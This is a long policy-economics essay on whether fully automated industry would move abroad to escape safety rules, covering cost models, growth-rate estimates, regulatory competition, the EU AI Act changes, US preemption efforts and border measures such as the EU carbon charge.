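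| Distance from suppliers adds 5% to energy and materials at both lax sites | **79.8** | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Compliance costs 10 instead of 3 | 86.8 | 83.8 | **78.2** |

The figure of 3.75 comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost around the clock and replaces about four workers who each cost $70,000 a year. The robot therefore costs about 10 cents for each dollar of yearly wages it replaces, and the data centre to run it adds 5 cents. Humanoid robots currently cost several times as much. If both costs were ten times higher, replacing the workers would take 37.5 of capital, close to the 40 in the main example. The price of robots changes the totals but not the order of the three sites.

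Differences in energy and supplier costs can easily change how the sites rank. Saving about 7% on energy and materials would make the site with weak institutions cheaper than the strict one, and a supplier penalty of about 3% is enough to keep the firm from moving to the permissive but stable site. An owner who found better power but worse suppliers abroad could reasonably decide either way. Still, the example suggests that strict countries should worry more about losing autonomous industry to each other, or to stable countries with lighter rules, than to failing states.

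### What robots have done to foreign investment so far

So far, robots have not clearly led firms to bring production home. *Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?*, a World Bank paper by de Nicola, Tan and Tang (2026), covers investment in new and expanded foreign sites among 65 countries from 2003 to 2021. Industries with more robots at home invested more abroad. In a simple comparison, a 1% rise in an industry's robots went with 0.1% more investment. The estimate was 0.8% when robots in countries with similar incomes were used as an instrument, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. About 70% of the effect came from more projects. Jobs per project did not change significantly, which suggests that robots at home complemented workers abroad rather than replacing them.

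Robots in the destination country did not significantly attract investment. De Nicola and colleagues conclude that access to markets, good institutions and input costs still determine where firms go. That is plausible, but their method can't test it because it compares industries within the same pair of countries in the same year. This removes the effect of anything the industries share, including courts and governments.

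Robots may make firms less willing to put up with instability. Faber, Kilic and colleagues (2025), in *Global value chains in a world of uncertainty and automation*, studied what 18 developed countries bought from 17 developing ones between 2000 and 2014. When uncertainty in the developing countries rose, industries in the developed countries came to rely more on domestic inputs, but only if robots could do much of their work. In those industries, a rise of one standard deviation in exposure to uncertainty cut demand for inputs from the developing world by about 10%. This fits the worked example, where cheap labour no longer makes up for the risk of weak institutions.

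Other studies disagree about the direct effect of robots on imports from poorer countries. Faber and colleagues cite work by Erhan Artuc and others in which robots in rich countries increased imports from developing ones, and earlier work by Marius Faber in which robots in the United States reduced imports from Mexico. Both results are possible because robots do some of the work that foreign workers did but also make firms more productive, and a growing firm may buy more from abroad for the tasks that robots can't do. Full automation would leave no such tasks, so firms would no longer have a reason to buy foreign labour, though they would still have reason to buy foreign copper or electricity-intensive aluminium.

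Firms often keep production abroad even when they have a reason to bring it home. *Reshoring to survive?* attributes this to "sticky" supply chains and the cost of automating. The San Francisco Fed's *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?* adds that finding new domestic suppliers takes time. Plants already in poor countries may therefore stay for years after cheap labour stops mattering, while new ones go elsewhere.

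### Would robots flee taxes?

Opponents of robot taxes often argue that robots would move to countries that don't tax them. *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, by the tax scholar Bret Bogenschneider, summarises their reasoning that robots are a kind of capital and capital moves away from taxes. It cites Joachim Englisch, who expects an extra tax on robots to make a country "significantly less attractive as an investment location".

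Bogenschneider replies that most capital is in high-tax countries, and that hardly anyone builds factories in the Cayman Islands. This is true but doesn't show that taxes don't deter investment. Those countries also have good courts, power grids and customers, so comparing them with tax havens doesn't isolate the effect of taxes. Studies that follow firms over time find that higher taxes modestly reduce physical investment.

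His explanation of why owners tolerate high tax rates is more convincing. Suppose a robot costs €100 and brings in €130 over its life, in today's money. If the owner puts it in a country that taxes profits at 10%, the owner pays €3 in tax. If the owner puts it in a country with a 30% rate and deducts its full cost from other profits there, the deduction saves €30. If the owner can also shift all the robot's income to the low-tax country, the tax on it is €13. The owner then gains €17 from the tax rules instead of losing €3, and so has a reason to put the robot in the high-tax country. Tax auditors would try to prevent this, and few firms could shift all of their income.

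The same trick doesn't work against a tax on the robot itself. Bogenschneider counts at least 11 proposed designs for robot taxes, one of which would tax robots as though they earned a wage. In the worked example, a 15% tax on the 25 in wages that the robots replaced would add 3.75 at the strict site, raising its total cost to 83.55, still slightly below the 83.8 at the site with weak institutions. The permissive but stable site's cost advantage over the strict site would grow from 1.6 to about 5.4. Opponents of robot taxes are right that some designs could drive new factories away, but a tax on profits is much easier for them to bear than a tax on each machine.

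### What a delay would cost

If automated industry grew as fast as Binder expects, a rule that delayed a plant would cost its owner far more than one that raised its running costs. He derives his growth rate from tables of what each of 402 US industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. An economy that can build its own workers can reinvest most of its output, so he uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which all its industries can grow together.

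His figure of about one doubling a year assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives a doubling time of 1.2 years after allowing for construction time and costlier mining, if factories run as hard as they would in an emergency. This lengthens to about 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output. Forethought's separate rough estimate, based on the value American factories produce each year relative to their capital, is also about a year, though Forethought expects the first doublings to take up to a few years in practice.

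If output doubles every T years, a producer that starts d years earlier will have 2^(d/T) times the output of an otherwise identical one. The table shows this ratio for two delays.

| Doubling time | Basis | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Binder's main estimate | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 years | With construction time and costlier mining | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 2.2 years | With consumption as well | 1.2 | 1.9 |
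| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots, according to Forethought | 1.1 | 1.3 |

In the worked example, delaying 140 of capital by one year costs 16.8 at an ordinary return of 12%, which is more than five years of compliance costs. If the owner could have doubled the capital in that year, the delay costs 140, or about 47 years of compliance costs. A ban delays the investment indefinitely, so it gives the owner an even stronger reason to build elsewhere.

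Running costs would also compound, because money spent on compliance can't buy more robots. Over ten years, a rule that permanently cut the growth rate by 4% would reduce growth as much as a delay of about five months. That loss is easy to underestimate from any single year, but it is much smaller than the loss from a two-year wait for a permit.

Fast growth would also make where owners build new plants matter far more than whether they move old ones. Suppose a country has 100 units of automated capacity, and the total doubles every year for three years, to 800. If owners moved half the original plants abroad but built all the new ones at home, 50 units would end up abroad, or 6% of the total. If they kept every original plant at home but built half the new ones abroad, 350 units would end up there, or 44%. A government that tracked only closures would miss most of the loss.

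However, a small host would not automatically overtake a large country that hesitated. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models how the existing economy gets automated industry started by investing in it each year. If I is this yearly investment and g is the growth rate of automated capital K, then after t years

K = (I/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

At g = 0.59, the rate that gives the 1.2-year doubling time, a country that invests $1 trillion a year has about $31 trillion of automated capital after five years. A host that attracts a tenth of that investment needs almost nine years to reach the same amount. If the first country waited two years before allowing robot factories, it would still overtake the host about six months after starting. If it waited four years, it would never catch up, as long as both kept growing at the same rate.

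Foreign owners could speed up the host's growth by sending it more capital. But Binder expects machine tools and construction workers to be scarce in the first years, and most of the machines are in countries that are already industrial. China alone accounts for 54% of new industrial robots, according to de Nicola and colleagues. A large country that hesitated could narrow the gap by buying robots from abroad once it changed its mind. For an individual owner, four times the output would probably not mean four times the profit, because Binder expects manufactured goods to become extremely cheap.

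Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, describes the roughly annual doubling as holding even under heavy regulation. If so, a country could regulate its robot factories strictly and still see them grow very fast, as long as it let them open. Companies would then have much more reason to move abroad to escape bans and long delays than to avoid the ordinary cost of inspections and safety equipment.

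### Doubts about the growth estimate

Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow, not how fast it will. Vasco Grilo makes this objection in a forum post sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the same interview. He argues that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. An explosion does look possible in theory. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economists' models of full automation, conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth.

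Robots may take much longer than expected to match human hands, because tasks people find easy, such as picking things up, are often the hardest for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which computers can do all cognitive work after about 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92. The example assumes that computing capacity grows by 20% a year. If capacity doubled every year instead, physical work would take about 27 years. Binder answers that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. If he is wrong, factories will need workers for decades, and wages will keep influencing where companies build them.

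Industrial robots have also made less difference so far than their makers promised. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found at best a small boost to productivity. Those robots mostly repeat programmed movements, so the finding is weak evidence about machines that can see and plan. It is still a reason not to assume that a robot that works in a demonstration will pay for itself in the six weeks Binder calculates.

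Chips could be a bottleneck. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* thought this plausible because even much higher spending might not make up for the long lead times in such a complex industry. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by building more capacity, though he acknowledged that he had not studied the industry in detail. A shortage would slow growth everywhere and give the countries that control chip supply more influence over where that growth happened.

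Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since people don't need a new car every other day. Owners could keep reinvesting for a long time, and rival states might build weapons without limit, but a peaceful world might well choose slower growth. Energy also limits growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. He also expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, and the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four.

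These objections weaken the argument about delay more than the argument about labour. If the number of robots doubles only every six years, an owner who builds two years earlier than a rival has about a quarter more output, instead of four times as much, and so has much less reason to hurry abroad. But a factory without workers still has no use for cheap labour, however slowly such factories spread.

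### A forecast by activity

The forecast below assumes that robots can do nearly all industrial work, that one large country has stricter safety rules than the rest, and that several stable countries with lighter rules are willing to host the factories. The percentages are rough judgements of the share of the strict country's new industrial capacity that would be built elsewhere in the first five years.

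| Activity | If rules add 3% to costs | If permits take two years longer | Likely destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Under 5% | Over half | Stable countries with spare power |
| Mining | Under 5% | 10–20% | Countries with similar ore |
| Heavy industry | 5–10% | 25–50% | Stable countries with cheap energy |
| Robot assembly | 5–15% | Over half | Existing manufacturing clusters |
| Hazardous research | 10–30% | Over half | Any permissive place that can host a few machines |

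Today's data centres suggest that computing would relocate much more readily to avoid delays than to cut costs. Mining would move least, because a company can't take the ore with it, although a long delay might lead it to open its next mine in another country. Iron ore and bauxite are common enough to give it some choice of where to mine.

The location of heavy industry would depend mostly on energy. Primary metals use 16 times as much electricity per unit of output as computers and electronics, according to Kahn and Mansur, so a smelter's owner would compare power prices before safety rules. The owner of a robot assembly plant would probably compare safety rules first, because assembly needs less power and ships a valuable product. Robot assembly depends on makers of motors, sensors and electronics, and the largest clusters of those are in countries that already have many factories. If the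 strict country had such a cluster, it could impose quite high compliance costs before owners left.

Hazardous research means early trials of machines or processes that could fail dangerously. These trials are the only activity on the list that might go in large numbers to a country with weak institutions. At a risk premium of five percentage points, a trial that uses 10 of capital instead of 140 costs only an extra 0.5 a year, so moving could be worthwhile even to avoid a rule that costs little to follow.

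Several observations would show this forecast is wrong. If owners built large automated factories in unstable countries that had neither cheap energy nor rare minerals, the cost of capital would matter less than the worked example suggests. Cheap insurance against expropriation could have the same effect, and the first sign would be lenders demanding lower returns. If robot makers left a country with good suppliers soon after it introduced an inspection rule costing 1% or 2%, the estimates for robot assembly would be far too low. If two-year permit delays didn't change the share of new factories built in strict countries, the estimates in the third column would be too high.

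The first few doublings in the number of capable robots will also be informative. If that number is still doubling only every five or six years once robots can do most factory work, Binder's reason to hurry will have largely disappeared. If it doubles every year and most new plants still go to countries with slow permits, then suppliers and customers influence where factories are built more than this forecast assumes. For hazardous research, the key evidence would be where companies first test robots that build other robots.

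## Do governments loosen rules to attract or keep industry?

Governments compete for industry, but the evidence that they cut taxes to do so is much clearer than the evidence that they loosen environmental rules. This competition could weaken oversight of autonomous industry even if few firms would leave. In the forecast above, a safety rule that adds 3% to costs drives away only a small share of a country's new factories. If ministers expect a much larger loss, they may drop the rule, and then nobody will find out that most of the factories would have stayed.

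### How fear can weaken rules when nothing moves

Suppose countries A and B each have robot factories worth 10 a year to them, mostly in tax. Each government can choose strict or lax safety rules. Lax rules lead to accidents that cost the country 3 a year. If only one country has lax rules, factories worth 5 a year move there from the other. The table shows what each country ends up with, A's figure first.

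| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A is lax | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by loosening its rules, and the same is true for B. Both therefore loosen their rules and end up with 7, although both could have had 10 by keeping them. No factory has moved, because the rules are again the same in both places. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

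The race to the bottom happens here because the factories at stake are worth more than the accidents cost. If factories worth only 2 would move, a country that loosened its rules would gain 2 and lose 3, so both would stay strict. A government loosens its rules when

value of the industry it expects to gain or keep > harm it expects from lax rules

Both sides of this inequality are estimates, and companies have a reason to exaggerate the left side, the value of the factories that would move. If they convince both governments that this value is 5 when it is really 2, both will loosen their rules. The two countries then never have different rules for long enough to reveal the true figure. A government can also underestimate the right side, for example by ignoring harm to people in a neighbouring country.

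Two governments can avoid a race to loosen rules by signing a treaty, or by each staying strict for as long as the other does. Under some conditions they can avoid it without cooperating. In 1988 the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab modelled communities that compete for capital by setting a tax on it and a limit on pollution. In their model, a community that doesn't tax capital stops loosening the limit at the right point, where going further would harm residents more than the higher wages would benefit them. A community that does tax capital loosens the limit too far, because each new factory also brings in revenue.

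The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in 1992 that a national minimum standard for pollution may only redirect states' competition for industry. States that can't offer laxer limits may offer lower taxes or weaker protection for workers instead.

### Have environmental rules fallen?

Economists have found little sign of a general race to the bottom in environmental rules. Copeland and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Bruce Carruthers and Naomi Lamoreaux, who found "little systematic evidence" of one among countries or US states. They also stress that few researchers have tested the idea directly. Most rich countries have tightened their environmental rules since the 1970s, so the effect of competition might appear only as slower tightening.

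US states provide a better test because many of them enforce the same federal laws. A state can't repeal a federal pollution limit, but it can inspect its factories less often. If states are racing to the bottom, those that enforce more strictly than their rivals should relax enforcement, while those that are already laxer should have no reason to tighten it.

Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) tested whether US states loosen enforcement to match laxer competitors but don't tighten it to match stricter ones. It covered air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to the states they competed with for investment, but not in this one-sided way. More recently, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, studied air pollution and surface mining over 35 years and did find the one-sided pattern, which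 in mining was stronger under Republican presidents. The newer result deserves more weight because it covers a much longer period, though it leaves out water and hazardous waste.

States enforce the federal surface-mining law, which regulates coal mining. They could compete over mines even though mines can't move, because a power station can buy its coal from another state, and production can shift as a result.

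Competition also affects how far states go beyond the federal minimum. Many have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid their own agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. Konisky's *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* used a survey of state environmental managers and found that they were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. This suggests that a country could keep strict rules for robot factories on paper while its inspectors enforced them less strictly. It doesn't show that firms would otherwise have left.

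### Standards that rose together

Competition can also push standards up, especially when they apply to a product instead of a factory. A limit on smoke from steelworks raises costs only for domestic producers, who can't easily raise their prices because imported steel costs the same as before. A limit on exhaust fumes applies to every car sold in the country, including imports. Copeland and colleagues explain that domestic carmakers therefore have less reason to oppose it.

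Domestic manufacturers may even want a stricter standard if it raises their foreign competitors' costs more than their own. Suppose a new safety standard adds €200 to the cost of a domestic robot and €500 to the cost of an imported one. If imports set the market price, the price rises by €500 and the domestic manufacturer gains €300 on each robot. Copeland and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Beverelli and others which found that developed countries tended to impose stricter product standards after cutting their tariffs, possibly to protect domestic industry.

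Federal law has let California, with federal permission, set tighter limits on car emissions than the national ones, and has let other states copy them. More than a dozen have done so. A carmaker could not escape the limits by moving its factory, so these states had little to lose by adopting them.

### The long fall in corporate tax rates

Governments have competed most clearly on corporate tax. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimate that the worldwide average rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 OECD countries between 1982 and 1999 and found that when other countries cut their average rate by one percentage point, a government typically cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this only among countries without significant controls on moving capital, and they attributed almost all the fall in rates to governments lifting those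 controls.

Although corporate tax rates fell, revenue from the tax did not shrink as a share of national income in OECD countries, partly because governments allowed fewer deductions and profits grew. Governments were also competing for profits that multinationals can move on paper, which a looser pollution limit would not attract. The fall in tax rates is therefore weak evidence that governments would cut safety rules as readily. It does show that they respond quickly when what they are competing for is mobile and they can easily compare each other's offers.

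In 2021, more than 130 countries tried to stop the race to lower corporate taxes by agreeing on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. In January 2026, they agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from the tax's main provisions, which shows that even a very broad agreement can have trouble binding the country with the most of these companies.

### Why the EU delayed its AI rules

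The EU has loosened parts of its AI Act, its main law on AI, though its lawmakers did not say that companies were leaving. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

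The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) reports that rules for AI used in areas such as critical infrastructure and employment will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as lifts will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

The change most relevant to robot factories is that most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, which should apply by August 2028. The regulation also tightened one rule by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

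In the opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attribute the delay mainly to technical standards and national authorities not being ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. These recitals do not mention firms leaving. The Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness, which is a broader concern than relocation. It did no formal impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical. It estimated that the changes would save businesses and public administrations €297 million to €433 million, but this figure measures the burden of the rules, not the investment they would have driven away.

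The closest thing to evidence of flight comes from the German engineering company Siemens. In April 2026 its chief executive, Roland Busch, said that most of its €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). This is better evidence than a general warning because it involves a named company and a definite sum. But Busch was speaking while negotiators were still deciding on the changes, and Siemens has many American customers, so some of the money would probably have gone there anyway.

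The trend article *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) reports that at the end of August, a month after the concession took effect, Busch was still urging the EU not to slow AI down through regulation.

### The American order against state AI laws

A different fear prompted President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which presents American leadership in AI as a matter of national and economic security. A&O Shearman's *White House Issues Executive Order Establishing A National Policy Framework* summarises the aim as sustaining American dominance through a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of a patchwork of state laws. The order also tells federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws.

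The stated worry was that the United States would fall behind, which could happen without any company moving abroad. There was little evidence of flight, since no leading developer is known to have left California because of its safety law. Following many different state laws is costly for companies, but a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lax one.

The federal government has also used its power to stop states from loosening rules to compete for industry. Graham (1998) recounts that when Congress wrote the main environmental laws of the early 1970s, a powerful argument for national action was that states would cut corners on pollution to attract business. Those laws set minimum standards for every state. The 2025 order instead aims to cap how strict state rules can be, and a low cap would give every state lax rules even if states weren't competing for industry.

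An executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, so the administration has needed courts, funding conditions or Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and the dispute was still unresolved in late November.

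### Data centres: from incentives to moratoria

American states have competed openly for data centres. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that 38 states offer them tax incentives, hoping to gain jobs, tax revenue and investment. Some states have also stopped towns and counties from restricting the centres. West Virginia bans local governments from limiting data centres "in any way", and its legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks.

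The declared purpose of these incentives was to attract industry, but the evidence for the promised benefits is mixed. The Brookings Institution found that data centres create some local jobs, though fewer than many supporters claim, and that many of these jobs end when construction finishes. Some researchers argue that the tax breaks cost states more than the data centres bring in.

Several states have since moved to limit data centres or their tax incentives. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a temporary moratorium on new data centres in 2026, citing their use of energy and water. Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill, but only because it made no exception for one project that already had approval. Area Development's *The AI Arms Race Comes to Your Backyard* (2026) reports that Illinois has paused its tax incentives for two years and that 12 other states, including Virginia, are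 considering similar steps. Local opposition led developers to cancel 25 projects in 2025, up from two in 2023.

Residents were getting few permanent jobs and feared higher electricity bills, so the left side of the inequality above had shrunk and the right side had grown. When a plant brings a place more harm than benefit, governments may compete to push it away, each hoping that another will take it. The legal scholar Peter Swire called this not-in-my-backyard politics "the race to the bottom in reverse". It can make rules too strict if every state wants computing but refuses to host the computers.

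New York and Illinois acted while most other states were still offering incentives, so the fear of losing data centres did not stop them. Both measures are too recent to show how many projects will go elsewhere.

### Is flight a good argument against AI rules?

Opponents of strict AI rules predict that developers will leave, as Sam Altman suggested in 2023, or that a rival will overtake the country that adopts them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) gives several examples of the second prediction. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and a month later OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Evidence that developers stay doesn't rule out the second prediction, because a country could keep all its companies and still fall behind.

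Abiri, a law professor, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that it makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, if rules slow innovation considerably, and if the lead makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions:

- Leads don't last, because AI spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
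- Clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and investment flows towards regulated markets.
- AI without safeguards would help hostile states and terrorists, and competing developers might deploy systems that nobody can control.

The first reply is persuasive for software but less so for factories. A rival can imitate a model within months, but it can't copy thousands of robot factories that quickly. If capacity doubled every year, as Binder calculates, a two-year lead would mean four times the output. Chinese developers now expect delays, which suggests that chip restrictions may also make leads in software last longer.

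The claim about investment has the same weakness as the early studies of pollution rules. Regulated markets also tend to be rich, so investment may flow there despite the rules.

Abiri's title describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's lax rules also endanger the others. Suppose that lax rules in either country also reduce the other country's payoff in the table by 3. If both are lax, each ends up with 4 instead of 7. But each still gains 2 by loosening its own rules, because it can't prevent the damage from the other country's lax rules. So showing that everyone would be safer with strict rules is not enough to stop the race. Abiri's argument gives a single government a reason to keep strict rules only if the harm at home from loosening them is larger than the advantage it would gain, which he also believes is true.

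Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold add companies to the game. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or try to evade the rules, and the government either tolerates the evasion or enforces the rules more widely, including on conduct abroad. Finally, companies can leave the market, as Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship.

When many governments regulate an industry, their main choice is whether to tolerate each other's different rules. If they do, companies can operate from wherever the rules are lightest, which is called regulatory arbitrage. If each country insists on its own rules, companies must build separate products and lose the savings of scale. Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *AI regulation*, expect this trade-off to encourage agreements among groups of like-minded countries, although national rivalry will often hinder them. They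 treat a US order of January 2025, which cancelled earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States.

They are more worried about regulatory capture, in which companies get governments to write rules that serve the companies' interests. If companies captured governments everywhere, the result would look the same as a race to the bottom, but a treaty would not fix it. A treaty can help governments that fear each other agree to stay strict, but captured governments would use it to agree on lax rules. The delay to the AI Act is compatible with fear, capture or a sensible response to missing standards, and the public reasons alone aren't enough to tell which mattered most.

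### Would a state living on robots compete harder?

A state that got its income from robot output would have less reason to compete for industry by cutting taxes, but might have more reason to loosen safety rules. Suppose a staffed factory pays 60 a year in local wages and 10 in tax. A government can waive the tax and still have the jobs. A factory without workers might pay 30 in tax and no wages, so a government that waived all the tax would gain almost nothing from hosting it. It would do better to keep most of the tax and offer lighter inspections instead. In Oates and Schwab's model, communities that depend on taxing capital also loosen their rules too far.

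How far a government loosened its rules would depend on whether it had to answer to the people at risk. If looser rules would attract factories worth 2 units a year but cause accidents that did residents 3 units of harm, a government that had to face those residents at elections would not loosen them. A government that could ignore two thirds of the harm would, because it would count only 1 unit of harm against the 2 units gained. Taxes on robots might make residents easier to ignore, because the government would no longer depend on residents' work or income tax.

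Oil states offer some evidence, but researchers disagree about it. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, perhaps because governments that don't need to tax their citizens can ignore them. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found no such effect.

Where residents can vote, the lack of jobs at autonomous factories might instead lead to stricter rules, as it has helped to do for American data centres. The government could give residents a reason to welcome more factories by sharing the revenue, as Alaska does by paying each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Residents would still bear the risk of accidents.

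Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and has strict offshore safety rules, and companies accept both because the oil is there. A state full of robot factories would have similar bargaining power over existing plants, but much less over future ones.

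## Which safety rules still bind when production moves abroad?

A safety rule that applies to a factory because of its location stops applying when production moves abroad. A government can still influence a foreign factory by regulating the factory's sales, purchases or ownership, or by agreeing on common rules with other governments.

| Kind of rule | Who has to comply | Example | How a foreign producer escapes |
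|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial rule | Anyone operating in the country | US limit on lead in the air | Produces elsewhere |
| Market-access rule | Anyone selling into the country | EU carbon border charge | Sells elsewhere |
| Input control | Suppliers of something production needs | US chip controls | Makes, hoards or smuggles the input |
| Owner rule | The country's own companies and citizens, wherever they operate | US law on data held abroad | Passes to a foreign owner |
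| Joint rule | Anyone within reach of the countries that agree | Port inspections of ships | Stays out of reach or wins an exemption |

Territorial rules still bind every plant that stays in the country. The American limit on lead in the air reduced pollution around American battery recyclers, but it could not protect people near the Mexican plants that took over some of the work.

### Rules on products and rules on production

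A government can test imported products at the border, for example by checking whether a robot arm stops when someone steps in front of it. Rules on how a factory operates are much harder to apply to imports. Testing a steel beam won't show whether the factory that made it has an emergency shutdown system.

The importing country therefore needs information from inside the foreign plant, and it can make access a condition of sale. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans, and it can block imports from any that fail or refuse an inspection. In 2008 it blocked more than 30 medicines from two Indian plants owned by Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2013 and paid $500 million. A country could treat foreign robot factories the same way, though this would affect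 only owners who wanted to sell there.

Trade law permits a country to set rules for how its imports are produced if it applies them fairly. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose boats did not use a device that lets sea turtles escape from nets. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges objected to the way the United States applied the ban. They accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States agreed to recognise other methods that protected turtles equally well.

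### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based (*Article 2*). It also applies to foreign developers and users of an AI system if its output is used in the EU. This second rule is partly meant to prevent circumvention, according to a recital of the Act. Without it, a European employer could pay a firm abroad to rank job applicants with an AI system that didn't meet EU requirements.

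The EU's AI Act would probably not cover an AI-run steelworks abroad, even if the plant sold all its steel in Europe. The Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of an AI system's output. The AI's decisions would take effect at the steelworks, and only the steel would reach Europe. An AI-controlled robot exported to Europe is different, because the AI arrives with the machine and the EU's machinery law applies to it.

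The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military or national-security purposes, AI built solely for scientific research, and most testing before a product goes on sale. Trials in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the Act would not cover a trial held abroad if nobody used its results in the EU. This gap for foreign trials matters more than the others because early trials of robots that build robots are among the activities most likely to move.

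The European Union also clarified in 2026 that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the new requirements apply, it can keep selling identical units without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, warn that some firms may arrange their business to fall outside the AI Act while still earning money from the EU.

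Most of the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so there are no results to judge. The nearest precedent is Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, which led OpenAI to change a product it had developed in the United States.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU has gone further with carbon than with AI, because it charges importers for how foreign factories make their goods. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide the producer emitted, with deductions for any carbon price paid abroad and for the free permits European producers still receive. The first certificate price, for early 2026, was €75.36, according to CMS's *EU CBAM*.

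If a foreign steelworks emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and a European works would get free permits for 1.3 tonnes, the importer pays for the remaining 0.7 tonnes, about €53 per tonne of steel. When the free permits end in 2034, the charge will be about €151 at the same carbon price. A steelmaker that leaves Europe to avoid the carbon price will then still pay it on whatever it sells back to Europe.

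Importers have not yet paid the EU's carbon border charge. The European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price now available* (2026) says they will start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports. But some exporters responded years earlier. In *Even the Announcement Matters*, Aytun, Berg and colleagues compared Turkish manufacturers that were more and less exposed to the charge. They found that after the EU announced it, the more exposed firms sold less to the EU and more to other countries, and invested more, particularly in machinery and equipment. The charge may therefore have encouraged some modernisation, but it also diverted some goods to markets where it doesn't apply.

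Exporters can also send Europe their cleanest goods and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the climate think tank Sandbag, calculates that Chinese exporters would face charges of €1,385 million a year by 2034 if their goods were as carbon-intensive as the national average. Sending Europe their lowest-carbon products would cut the bill to €303 million. They would then make a net gain of €147 million, because the end of free permits should raise prices in Europe. This would be easy for steelmakers, since the flat steel that China exports under the charge is only 0.8% of its production. The owner of a hundred robot factories could similarly open one to European inspectors, supply Europe from it, and run the other 99 without European inspection.

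Checking foreign plants is also expensive. Neder estimates that a company exporting less than 550 tonnes of flat steel a year may do better to accept the EU's default emissions figure than to measure its own emissions. A company that accepts the default gains nothing by cutting its emissions.

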